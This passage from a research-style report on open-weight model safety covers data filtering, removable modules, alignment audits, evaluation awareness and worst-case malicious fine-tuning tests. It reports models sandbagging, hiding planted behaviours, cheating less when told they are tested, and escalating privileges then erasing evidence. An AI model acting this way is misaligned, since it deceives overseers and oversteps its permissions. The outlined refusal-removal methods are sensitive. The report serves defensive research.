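A model trained on filtered data can still understand what it reads. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by having Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included the abstract. An agent with a search tool could find such papers on its own.

The team could prevent this by adding circuit breaking, a form of later training that disrupts a model's internal processing of a harmful subject. Models with both safeguards struggled to answer the questions even when the answer was provided. But an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstracts defeated every combination of safeguards in the study.

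How much this matters isn't obvious. O'Brien and colleagues argue that someone who can find the right papers with a search tool could read them without a model, so the model adds little. That seems right for a single fact in an abstract, but it is less convincing for a novice who needs help connecting fifty papers, which is the kind of work people use capable models for.

The same property helps a provider that hosts a filtered model, because the provider can connect a database of dual-use papers for verified researchers and withhold it from everyone else. Once the weights are public, anyone can connect such a database.

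### How far the results carry

Other evidence on filtering is mixed. Casper and colleagues cite *Deep Ignorance* and work by Chen and others at Anthropic (2025) as evidence that filtering can greatly reduce a model's knowledge of biological risks. But they also cite a study in which filtering was ineffective for OpenAI's gpt-oss models, and suggest that the details of the filter matter. Developers seldom publish those details, such as how much data they removed. A safety case that cites filtering should include them, along with the results of knowledge tests on the finished model.

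Estimates of how hard filtering is to undo also differ widely. Glarou and Jaggi removed the fifth of their training data that was most medical. They then counted how many tokens of medical papers each filtered model had to be trained on before it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model did.

| Study | Model size (parameters) | Subject removed | Tokens to undo RMU | Tokens to undo filtering | Tokens to undo a newer method |
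|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | Biological threats | – | Still resistant at about 300 million | – |
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | Biology | 13 million | 85–92 million | 92 million (removable part) |
| Glarou and Jaggi | 1 billion | Medicine | 0.15 million (on top of filtering) | 0.10 million | 2.09 million (suppression) |

In Glarou and Jaggi's test, training on about 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of one novel, undid the filtering. The target was easier to reach than in the other studies because their unfiltered model had learned medicine from web pages and wasn't especially good at predicting research papers. A little training on such papers was enough for the filtered model to match it. The figures are useful for comparing methods within a study, but a developer can't apply them to its own model.

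Glarou and Jaggi made filtering harder to undo by using some of the removed documents in training. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on these documents, to make the model worse at predicting medical text. At the largest model size they tested, an attacker then needed 20 times as much retraining as with filtering alone, up from three times at the smallest size. That was still only two million tokens, which is very little. O'Brien and colleagues tried training on documents full of false biology, but this often raised the models' biothreat scores, perhaps because it made them better at guessing.

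### Training a capability into a part that the developer can leave out

Filtering removes knowledge for every user, including people who need it to make vaccines. A developer that wants to keep it for some users can instead train it into a separate part of the model and delete that part before release. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler et al., 2024) introduced a way to do this by controlling which weights each training example can change.

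Shilov and colleagues developed the idea further by reserving a small share of the model's weights for the dangerous subject. Text labelled as dangerous can change only those weights, while the model learns from text labelled as safe with the reserved weights switched off. At the end of training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero. In their Wikipedia test, the resulting model withstood as much retraining as one trained on the most strictly filtered data. The method slowed the learning of general knowledge by about 6%.

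Reserving weights for dangerous knowledge also tolerates labelling mistakes better than filtering does, and such mistakes are common. Shilov and colleagues note that when the classifier from *Deep Ignorance* is set to catch 98% of hazardous documents, only about 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous. If an ordinary filter misses a dangerous document, training on it can change weights throughout the model. With reserved weights, an unlabelled dangerous document still tends to change mostly the reserved weights, because they already handle the subject.

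In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) gave one model four removable modules, for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Removing a module had much the same effect as never training on that subject, so one training run replaced the five needed to train each version they wanted separately. A provider could publish the weights without the virology module and offer the complete model on its own servers to verified scientists. It would then need to monitor only the hosted version for virology misuse.

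The main caveat is that Roland and colleagues retrained on only about half a million tokens per subject, and they expect a better-equipped attacker to recover some of the ability. An attacker could also steal the module or the complete model, so the developer has to guard both.

Most of this work requires training a model from scratch, which is expensive. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes a way to move dangerous knowledge after pretraining in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many sub-networks. The developer trains the knowledge into designated sub-networks and trains the others to work without them. The developer can then remove the designated sub-networks. Retraining might restore the knowledge from any traces left elsewhere, as it does after unlearning, so a developer should test for that before relying on the method.

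### Which dangers can a developer take out?

Filtering suits knowledge that a model can get only from particular documents. The WMDP questions include one about which mutations appeared in an experiment on airborne flu, and a model that has never read about the experiment can't easily guess the result. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that this explains why filtering worked for them but has failed against toxic language. A model doesn't need precise information to be rude or to go along with a harmful request. Some models trained without toxic text were easier to manipulate, possibly because they had never learned what to avoid.

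Casper and colleagues conclude from the research so far that the effects of filtering last when developers remove a whole scientific or engineering field, but not when they remove a niche topic. Removing a whole field makes the model less helpful when most of the knowledge in that field is useful. For example, a model without virology is a poor assistant for a hospital's infectious disease ward.

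Offensive cyber skill is even harder to separate from legitimate skills. A programmer who finds a memory error to fix it has already done much of the work needed to exploit it, and the same is presumably true of a model. A developer could filter out published exploits and hacking tutorials, but a model that writes good software would still have the skills that this material draws on. Casper and colleagues list this overlap between attack and defence as an open question.

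Roland and colleagues trained their removable cybersecurity module on cybersecurity papers and measured how well the model predicted more such papers. A model could do badly on that test and still be able to break into a server. In a safety case for a strong coding model, the developer shouldn't claim that filtering has removed the model's cyber ability unless they have tested it on actual hacking tasks.

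Even in biology, a model that reasons well might work out what the filter removed. Casper and colleagues cite research in which models inferred knowledge from pieces scattered through their training data, and they ask whether dangerous abilities could emerge from data that passed a filter. Shilov and colleagues worry that larger models learn more from each example, so a few missed documents could be enough to teach them what the filter was meant to remove. An agent can also fill gaps by searching the web. The models in these studies were all far less capable than the best open-weight models of late 2026.

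There are two good replies. First, much of biology consists of experimental results that nobody could have predicted, however well they reasoned. Second, in the tests so far, filtering has become more effective as models have grown. Roland and colleagues found that the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened as the models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), Rathi and Radford found a similar trend when they removed individual words instead of whole documents, though they say it should be tested beyond 7 billion parameters.

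The trend is less reassuring than it looks, because these studies mostly measured how well models predict text or answer short questions. They didn't give a model hours to reason about a problem with a library of permitted papers. Filtering probably keeps specific experimental findings from a strong reasoner that has no search tool, but it probably does much less to stop one from devising a workable method from general principles. Nobody has publicly tested either claim on a frontier model, so a developer that relies on filtering has to test its own model with tools and plenty of time to reason.

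### Filtered models in the four offline cases

The clinic gets the full benefit of filtering, since no jailbreak can extract facts the model never learned. If the clinic connects the model to a medical search engine, the model regains access to some of the filtered information. The clinic may also find the model weak on infectious diseases and need a hosted version for that work.

Filtering is the best of these methods for a firm that fine-tunes carelessly, because ordinary data doesn't contain the missing knowledge. But a firm that works in the filtered field, such as a vaccine company, may restore much of what the developer removed by training the model on its own research. It then has to protect the model as one that contains dangerous knowledge.

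Filtering training data gives partial protection against deliberate tampering when the danger is specific scientific knowledge, and very little when it is cyber skill. An attacker has to find suitable material and retrain the model at length, which will stop many amateurs but not a well-funded team. That team may then publish its version, which amateurs could use. Developers should therefore state in the safety case how much retraining their model withstood, and assume that someone will eventually do more.

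A forgotten agent still lacks the filtered knowledge but may be able to look it up if it has internet access. If the developer filtered the data before training, a stolen copy lacks the knowledge too, just as a downloaded copy does. If the developer only deletes a module before release, a thief who copies the complete model from the developer's servers gets the dangerous knowledge.

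## Audit the model's internals and aims before release

Filtering limits a model's knowledge, but a model can also cause harm through its tendencies. It might quietly favour one country's interests, for example, or deliberately do badly on tests for dangerous abilities. Training can produce such tendencies by accident, or a malicious developer can plant them, and ordinary use may not reveal them. In an alignment audit, investigators look for these tendencies by questioning the model and placing it in staged situations. In an interpretability audit, they also examine the model's internal workings.

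Auditors need the weights or close access to them, but they don't need to watch anyone use the model, so a provider can finish an audit before release. The findings apply to any unmodified copy, wherever it runs, but only under conditions like those in the tests. Offline operators often change both the weights and the conditions.

### Reading a model's internal activity

As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. The simplest tool for reading them is a linear probe, like the one in Anthropic's filters. Auditors fit the probe on examples, such as honest and dishonest answers, so that it scores the dishonest ones higher.

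A newer tool, the natural language autoencoder, puts activations into sentences. It consists of two models that developers train together. One model, V, writes a description of an activation h, and the other, R, tries to rebuild h from the description alone. Training minimises

‖h − R(V(h))‖²

so the description has to carry much of the information in the activation. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, recount how Anthropic used the tool on an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. The model had found a way to gain extra privileges on a computer and then removed the evidence. The descriptions of its activations characterised the clean-up as an attempt to avoid detection, which is hard to establish from the actions alone. Similarly, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 sometimes took destructive actions to finish a user's task while its internals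 indicated that it recognised them as transgressive.

The descriptions can also be wrong. Bazzani and Mossing reduced the number of false claims by having another model reward true ones, but found that longer training could make the tool worse at some auditing tasks even as R got better at rebuilding activations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) raises the more basic problem that researchers can't check how well the tool finds hidden aims in a production model, because they know the truth about a hidden aim only if somebody planted it.

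### An audit that the auditors lost

AISI researchers tested auditing methods on faults that colleagues had planted, in a contest between two teams of three or four people (Taylor, Black et al., 2025, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*). Sandbagging means that a model conceals its true abilities.

The first team fine-tuned five models. Two did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, which let the team confirm that they still had the ability. The other three were honest, but the team could give any model odd habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives, to mislead the auditors.

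The second team received the five models, their test results and a weaker model that it knew to be honest. It had to say which models were sandbagging and on which tests. To win, it had to put the probability of sandbagging at 90% or more for each sandbagger and at 50% or less for each honest model, and support its accusations with clear evidence.

| Round | Time | Methods allowed | Models judged correctly |
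|---|---|---|---|
| First | 160 person-hours | Reading transcripts, trying prompts, deception probes | 1 of 5 |
| Second | 80 person-hours | The same, plus fine-tuning the models | 2 of 5 |

In the first round, the auditors missed one sandbagger and accused all three honest models of sandbagging. They had relied too much on transcripts and prompts, and the honest models' odd habits made them look suspicious. The first team had trained the missed sandbagger to imitate a real weaker model, so its mistakes looked natural. The probes correctly pointed to deception in one model, but double negatives set off false alarms, and the auditors couldn't tell which results to trust.

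Being allowed to train the models helped the auditors most. After fine-tuning on a single correct answer to a test question, both sandbagging models performed at full strength, and the auditors identified the one they had missed. But the same training sometimes improved honest models too, so a higher score didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers use such training to remove possible sandbagging rather than rely on detecting it.

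The experiment may be harder than real audits because the first team trained the models specifically to fool evaluators. But a password-locked model may be easier to unlock than one that sandbags in pursuit of its own goal. One contest also can't provide a reliable success rate.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) come closer to providing one in *AuditBench*. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country, and trained them not to confess. An AI investigator then examined each model many times and made ten guesses per attempt. With ordinary chat, one of the guesses was right in 35.5% of attempts.

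The best tool raised the success rate to 58%. It had a helper model write many openings for the target to continue as plain text, outside the chat format in which the target had learned to conceal its behaviour. A hosted chat service may not allow this, but anyone with the weights can do it. Tools that read or altered activations helped less. They raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on one group of models, but barely helped on models that had learned their behaviour from example conversations. One such tool, meant to push the target towards honesty, cut overall success to 22.3%.

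Taylor is more optimistic in a personal post, where he writes that auditors can usually find a planted goal today if the model is aware of having it. He adds that auditors may be "playing on easy-mode" compared with what auditing more capable models will require. Until audits succeed more reliably, a safety case should give limited weight to a clean result and include the rate at which the same auditors find planted faults.

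### Audits end, but probes have to keep running

UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* distinguishes auditing a model before deployment from monitoring it in use. The same probe can be used for both, but each use requires different things from the people involved.

In an audit, a specialist runs the probe on a few thousand test conversations, studies the results and writes a report. The findings then hold without further work from anyone. A probe that runs during use is a control measure, so it works offline only if the operator installs it and responds to high scores.

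An operator can run a linear probe on everything a model reads and writes because it takes little compute. Natural language autoencoders take too much compute to apply to every word of a long session, so they suit audits and investigations better than live supervision.

False alarms also matter more in live use than in an audit. An auditor can spend a day on one odd reading, but a clinic will probably switch off a probe that flags double negatives. A developer that publishes a probe should therefore also publish its false-alarm rate on ordinary work.

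### What the audit certifies, and what voids it

An audit report should identify the audited file by its cryptographic hash, a short string computed from the file that in practice changes if anyone alters even one weight. An operator can then check whether its copy is the audited one. The report should also list the system prompts, tools and settings the auditors used, because the same weights can behave differently when these change.

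Fine-tuning is the clearest reason to audit again. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) repeated each fine-tuning run five times with different random seeds and tested every saved version on 440 unsafe requests. Fine-tuning lowered safety, as in earlier studies, and also made the test results less consistent. A firm that retrains its model every month on similar data therefore can't assume that last month's result still holds.

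Merging combines the weights of two models, or adds a separately trained set of changes to one. Sheshadri and colleagues made their test models by combining two sets of changes, one that gave the model its hidden behaviour and another that taught it to conceal that behaviour. Someone who merges a well-audited model with a stranger's add-on could therefore introduce both a fault and the means of hiding it.

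Compression, or quantization, stores each weight less precisely so that the model fits on a smaller machine. People who run models on laptops often use compressed versions that someone else made. *Q-resafe* (2025) treats compression as a safety risk of its own and proposes a way to repair the affected models. A compressed model may differ only slightly from the original, but an audit of the full-size model doesn't establish how much it differs.

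An operator can change a model's behaviour without changing its weights. The hidden behaviours in *AuditBench* belonged to a fictional assistant called PRISM-4, and the researchers audited the models with a system prompt that gave them that name. An audit under another prompt might have missed those behaviours. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 was slightly more susceptible to harmful system prompts than its predecessor, although it did better on most other measures of alignment. Some models also let the operator turn step-by-step reasoning on or off, and *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) tests the two modes separately because safety can differ between them.

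Auditors who inspect a model's internals still need to test it under new conditions. Bazzani and Mossing cite research in which several tools for reading activations, including their own, were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether a changed prompt would change the model's behaviour.

| Change | What to redo | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Audit the tuned model against the original | The firm that tuned it, or an auditor with its training data |
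| Merging | Full audit, including for concealment | Whoever merged the models, or an outside laboratory |
| Compression | Main behaviour tests and a sample of the internal checks | The developer for common sizes, otherwise the publisher of the file |
| New tools | Staged tests with those tools | The operator |
| New system prompt or reasoning mode | Behaviour tests under the new setting | The operator |

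Auditing a model again after fine-tuning can take less work than the first audit because the auditor can compare the tuned model with the original. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) describes AI agents that inspect the fine-tuning data, test both versions and rate the risk. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports on tools that describe how a tuned model's activations differ from the original's. The tool that performed best on average was a simpler method that needs no training of its own, so a small firm could use it more easily.

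Most people who alter a model have no duty to audit its internals or aims. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) points out that organisations may take fine-tuned models from public sites without repeating the original safety work. A safety case that covers derivatives should therefore name who will audit them, or make no claims about the derivatives' aims if nobody will.

### When the model suspects a test

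Audits assume that a model behaves the same in tests as in real use. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, asked 12 models to sort transcripts into tests and real use. They measured the probability that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and within each closed family, the newest model scored highest. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reports that Neo Research found the same ability in two open models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

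A model's awareness that it is being tested matters most if it changes what the model does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines the company's figures for Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic analysed the model's internals and linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. It didn't report whether those choices were better or worse than the ones the model would otherwise have made.

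In a quick experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) told Claude Fable 5.2 that its task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The model's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. The same sentence lowered the rate for the previous model, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. The experiment used one artificial task, and peralice calls the result tentative.

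Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar real situations, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did. Correct and incorrect descriptions of the purpose moved its results in opposite directions. This may explain peralice's result, since the added sentence also described what the benchmark measured.

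A developer therefore can't apply a standard correction to its audit results. OpenAI learned the direction of the error by comparing its results with production data. As another check, auditors with the weights can weaken the internal signals associated with suspicion and run the test again. When Anthropic did this to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model mentioned tests less and misbehaved more, according to a talk published as *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*. But *the safe to dangerous shift is a fundamental problem* argues that researchers need deployment data to confirm that any such measure of awareness works.

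A provider that hosts its model can correct a mistaken audit later. OpenAI paused internal use of one model after incidents, built new tests from the failures, and found that improving on those tests led to safer behaviour in production. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) combines the company's alignment assessment with arguments about how it would limit the harm from a misaligned model. The report also describes the monitoring of internal use in detail, and lists as a limitation that the model may have recognised tests without anyone noticing.

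When a provider publishes weights without having hosted the model, the case for its safety depends more on the audit, and the provider will have no production data with which to correct the audit's mistakes. The provider can make the audit somewhat more realistic by using data from a model it does host. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes how OpenAI tests a new model on anonymised conversations from a recent deployment. But people who run a model offline may use it quite differently from a provider's hosted customers.

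*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test. In a safety case for open weights, such a refusal should count as missing evidence, however well the model behaved.

### Public weights let outsiders check the audit

Outside auditors of a closed model can use only the access its developer grants. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, says evaluators check whether a model knows it is being tested mainly by reading its chain of thought, when the developer makes it available. This check would miss a model that recognises a test but doesn't write that down. OpenAI acknowledges that outsiders generally can't get the data from real use that is most informative about a model's behaviour, because user conversations are private.

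Public weights let anyone read activations, use raw text completion and retrain the model, which was the access that helped most in AISI's contest, though they don't supply the missing conversations. Outsiders can repeat the developer's audit, try it in another language or with other tools, and return to the same weights years later with better methods. They can publish what they find without the developer's permission. Casper and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek R1 with enabling independent safety research on a model near the frontier.

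Outside research on published weights has a real benefit, but a safety case written before release can't rely on findings that don't exist yet. Outsiders may study only the most famous models, and they usually lack the training data. A developer could get much of the benefit earlier by giving several independent teams the weights before publication, with enough time to retrain the model and the right to publish their results.

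### What the audit is worth in each offline case

The clinic that runs the model unchanged can rely on the audit more than any other offline user. It should check that the hash of its copy matches the audited model's, and test the model with its own system prompt and tools if the auditors used different ones. The audit could still be wrong if the auditors missed hidden faults or if the model behaved differently because it recognised the tests.

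If a firm fine-tunes the model carelessly, the original audit is only a baseline. The firm has the original model and its own training data, so it is well placed to commission a comparison of the tuned model with the original. Until it does, a safety case should make no claim about the tuned model's aims.

The audit gives no protection against someone who deliberately tampers with the weights. The auditors examined the weights before they were changed, and the danger comes mainly from that person's aims rather than the model's. They may also read a published audit to learn which weaknesses to exploit.

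If a forgotten agent still has its original weights, the audit may be the best available evidence of how it will act, but few audits test a model that runs for months without anyone responding to it. A thief can change a stolen copy, and the audit then no longer applies to that copy. If the model copied itself out against its developer's wishes, either the audit missed the tendency or the developer knew about it and relied on controls that failed.

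## Test what the model can do once its safeguards are gone

The results of auditing the weights a developer is about to publish don't apply to altered copies, and Toh and Jain argue the same of evaluations in general. The developer therefore has to judge the release by what a capable adversary could turn the model into. In practice, its staff attack the model before release, making a copy as dangerous as they can and measuring how dangerous it is.

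Few developers have reported testing what their models can do without safeguards. According to Dombrowski and colleagues, Meta reported testing its Llama models for weapons risks but published neither methods nor results, and DeepSeek reported no safety evaluations for R1. Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing it with malicious fine-tuning before release. Tse and colleagues call such tests a necessary step before open release.

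### Tampering as a way to test

Testers who use only prompts can show that a model is at least as dangerous as the worst answer they got, but not that they found the worst. Engineers design buildings to withstand loads well above those they expect. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) apply the same principle to models by testing them with attacks on their weights or internal activity.

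One study tested this on 65 versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, nearly all of them trained to forget hazardous biology. On 64 of the 65, the better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much knowledge as the best of five prompt attacks. Fine-tuning also matched or beat a private prompt attack from AISI on 60. A provider that never publishes its weights can therefore use fine-tuning to get a cautious estimate of what future jailbreaks might extract. However, all 65 versions came from the same model, so the pattern may be weaker in others.

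### The procedure

A worst-case test has five steps:

1. **Choose the adversary.** Decide how skilled the attackers are, how much money and time they have, and what data they can get. These choices set the limits for everything that follows.
2. **Remove the refusals.** Check that the model now complies with almost every harmful request and that its general ability has survived. A clumsy removal can damage the model and make it look safer than it is.
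3. **Train it for the dangerous task.** Use the kind of material the chosen adversary could collect, and keep some test questions out of the training.
4. **Add tools.** Give the model what an attacker would give it, such as a web browser, a command line and repeated attempts.
5. **Compare the results.** Set them against human experts, models people can already get, and a danger threshold fixed beforehand.

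Testers who succeed have built a dangerous model, so they must guard or delete it. OpenAI did not publish the weights of its altered versions and described its methods only in outline.

### The safety gap

Dombrowski and colleagues summarise steps 2 and 5 in one number. They estimate a model's usable dangerous ability as

accuracy × compliance

where accuracy is the share of WMDP questions it answers correctly and compliance is the share of harmful requests it carries out. The safety gap is this product after removal of the safeguards minus the product before.

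A hypothetical model that answers 75% of the questions correctly and complies with 5% of harmful requests scores 0.75 × 0.05 = 0.0375. If someone removes its refusals, accuracy falls to 74% but compliance rises to 95%, so the score becomes 0.74 × 0.95 = 0.703. The gap is about 0.67, and the new score is nearly 19 times the original despite the slightly lower accuracy.

The researchers measured the gap in Llama 3 models with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters. Accuracy on the biology questions rose with model size, from about 55% to about 85%, and removing the safeguards hardly changed it. The original models typically complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous requests, while the altered ones complied with up to 95%. Multiplying accuracy by a compliance rate of 95% gives a score of about 0.52 for the smallest model and about 0.81 for the largest.

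The gap therefore widened as the models grew, including in Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 family. With safeguards intact, most of the Llama models scored below 0.05 regardless of size. Someone who tested them only as shipped would have concluded that the largest was about as harmless as the smallest.

A model that never refuses has a gap near zero because it has no refusals to remove, so a small gap doesn't mean that a model is safe. The score after removal is the better guide to a release decision, while the gap measures how far ordinary tests understate the danger. Even the score after removal needs careful interpretation, since a model that guesses every answer and always complies would get 0.25.

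### OpenAI's attack on gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as possible. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) assumes a technically skilled adversary with strong training software, a computing budget in the millions of dollars, and the ability to collect specialist data. This adversary could retrain the model extensively but could not build a similar one from scratch.

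Extra reinforcement learning brought refusals of unsafe requests close to zero without reducing the model's general ability. The team then trained one version for biology, teaching it to use a web browser and training it on specialist data, including laboratory protocols into which OpenAI's o3 model had inserted mistakes. They trained another version for hacking on 264 security puzzles that require breaking into or decoding something to find a hidden string.

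For comparison, the team used three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and the closed model o3. OpenAI had already judged o3 below its "High" danger level, which in biology means that a model can meaningfully help novices create known threats.

| Test | Expert score used for comparison | gpt-oss after malicious training |
|---|---|---|
| Written answers on creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above the experts, below o3 |
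| Unwritten laboratory knowledge, multiple choice | 80% | Below the experts, about level with o3 |
| Finding errors in published protocols | 54% | Below the experts and o3 |
| Finding errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | Below the experts and o3, above the open models |
| Professional-level security puzzles | None | Below o3 |
| Attacks on simulated networks | None | No successes without hints |

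The first row shows why the shipped model was the wrong one to test. It scored zero because it refused to answer, but after further training it beat the experts.

Training the model for hacking made little difference. It usually failed for general reasons, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up on a promising approach too soon. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts at each professional puzzle to solve 75% of them. They considered that feasible for someone privately searching open-source code for flaws, but a deterrent for an attacker trying to go unnoticed on a live system.

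OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives two reasons for release. The company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model stayed below High in biology and hacking even after malicious training, and OpenAI concluded that release would not significantly advance the biological abilities of open models. The second conclusion depended partly on timing. OpenAI first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, which the altered gpt-oss generally beat in tests by SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biotechnology risks. Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 then came out and scored close to the altered gpt-oss, which strengthened OpenAI's argument without making gpt-oss any safer.

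Outside experts also checked the method. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI adopted nine. One led OpenAI to add the training data on faulty protocols. But OpenAI asked only for improvements it could make within 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether releasing the weights was wise. METR also worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI approved METR's published account.

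METR's main remaining concern was the danger threshold. OpenAI told METR that it had set thresholds for biology in advance, but did not reveal them or the reasoning behind them. METR could therefore judge how hard OpenAI had tried to make the model dangerous, but not how far below the thresholds the model remained.

### Thinking Machines' tests of Inkling

In 2026 Thinking Machines published the weights of two models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, after testing them. Its staff tested the models' dangerous knowledge, responses to harmful requests and use of tools, and some tests covered images and sound in 17 languages. Four outside organisations then tested early versions: FAR.AI for weapons and hacking, Apollo Research for scheming and sabotage, Scale AI for general misuse, and Handshake AI for conversations with vulnerable users.

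To test the worst case, the company fine-tuned both models to comply with harmful requests and repeated its weapons and hacking evaluations. It reports that the altered models provided no new help and remained comparable to existing open-weight models. It concluded that release was unlikely to add material risk beyond what existing open-weight models already posed. It also considered whether Inkling's handling of images and sound, or the ease of customising it, might make harmful abilities easier to use.

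This is a weaker test than OpenAI's. Thinking Machines describes removing refusals, but not training the models to become better at biology or hacking. It reports conclusions without scores, so readers can't tell how close the comparison was. It also justifies release only by comparison with existing models, whereas OpenAI also claimed that gpt-oss stayed below a fixed danger level. Thinking Machines acknowledges that matching existing models is "important but not sufficient", and that its approach will have to change as its models approach the frontier.

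### How a worst-case test can mislead

A weak attack can make a dangerous model look safe. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were small and contained no real, previously unknown software flaws. They used simple agent software, and they did not try restoring the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. Other kinds of tampering, such as merging models or pruning them (deleting some of their weights), have been studied less than fine-tuning. Trying every combination is impractical, and Casper and colleagues say researchers don't yet know which attacks they can safely skip. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise calls it unclear how to estimate the worst case rigorously. A safety case should therefore state how much effort the testers spent and whether the model was still improving when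 they stopped.

Attackers also gain better tools after the release. OpenAI used o3 to write some of its malicious training data in 2025, and an attacker can now use a much stronger model to do the same. New agent software can also make an old model more capable. A developer that can't withdraw its model should leave a margin for later improvements, because a model just below a danger threshold at release may later cross it.

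Multiple-choice questions are a poor substitute for the work an attacker has to do. Someone who can pick the right answer about a virus may still be unable to grow it, so a high score can exaggerate the danger. A high score can also hide damage to the model. When Dombrowski and colleagues fine-tuned Llama models to comply, accuracy on the multiple-choice benchmark WMDP held up, but the quality of written answers to harmless questions fell by 10 to 30 points. Editing the refusals out directly caused no such loss, so an attacker who used that method would have a better model.

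Trials with people measure more directly how much a model helps its users. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes a trial from March 2026 in which novices answered biosecurity questions about four times as accurately with AI models as with internet search alone. Answering questions is still not laboratory work, and the result depends on who takes part and how long they have.

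Wallace and colleagues did not maliciously train the three rival open models, so they underestimated how dangerous those models could become. This makes their claim about added risk more cautious, because a rival that nearly matches the altered gpt-oss without such training might do better with it. But it also leaves the danger of the baseline models unknown. If one developer releases a dangerous model untested, the next developer can cite it as evidence that its own release adds little risk.

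Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases could raise the danger to a high level without any single large step. The baseline set by existing open models has since risen. By October 2026, Epoch's *Open-weight models* reported that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes into working exploits before users received the update. Showing that a new model is no more dangerous than existing open models is therefore less reassuring than it was in 2025. Whether to judge a release by the risk it adds is a separate question for the safety case.

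### Match the test to the release and the adversary

A test that suits a hosted model may be far too weak for one that anyone can download and change. Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) propose a four-part standard for open-weight models in the RAND paper *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*. They reviewed 37 model families released between 2025 and April 2026. Only one met all four parts, and most met none.

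Tse and colleagues write that when developers publish weights, worst-case analysis has to include fine-tuning, changes to internal states, direct editing, pruning, compression, merging, distillation and planted backdoors. A company that only sells hosted fine-tuning could reasonably start with attacks its customers can carry out through the service, but it would still need broader tests in case its weights are stolen.

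Developers also need to say which attackers they are testing against. Zhang surveyed the safety policies of 12 developers and found that their descriptions of attackers varied widely. The start-up Magic describes a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing. Others mention only "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" actors without defining those terms, and the policies of Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia don't describe an attacker. Major developers of open-weight models, such as DeepSeek and MiniMax, have published little about the attackers they consider, though they have the least control over their models after release.

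In a master's project, Zhang proposes that developers specify six attributes before testing begins, much as medical researchers register a trial's plan. No developer has yet shown that this improves release decisions, but applying it to the gpt-oss study does reveal gaps.

| Attribute | Adversary in the gpt-oss study |
|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | Strong knowledge of machine learning |
| Prior knowledge of the dangerous field | Enough to collect specialist data |
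| Organisation | Not specified |
| Infrastructure | Strong software for reinforcement learning |
| Money | Millions of dollars for computing |
| Time | Not specified |

The missing time limit affects how to read the results. An attacker with months to spare can make 367 attempts at a puzzle, while one who needs to act this week may manage five. A tester has to know which attacker the case is about before deciding how many attempts to allow the model.

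A safety case may also need to consider separately who alters the model and who uses it, because a developer that assumes a lone amateur will do both could badly underestimate the risk. OpenAI's biology threshold concerns help for novices. Few novices could carry out the training in its study, but they wouldn't need to if a skilled team did it once and published the retrained weights. METR notes that its review did not cover a related danger, in which a biology start-up retrains the model extensively for legitimate work and then releases the weights.

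### Which offline copies the result covers

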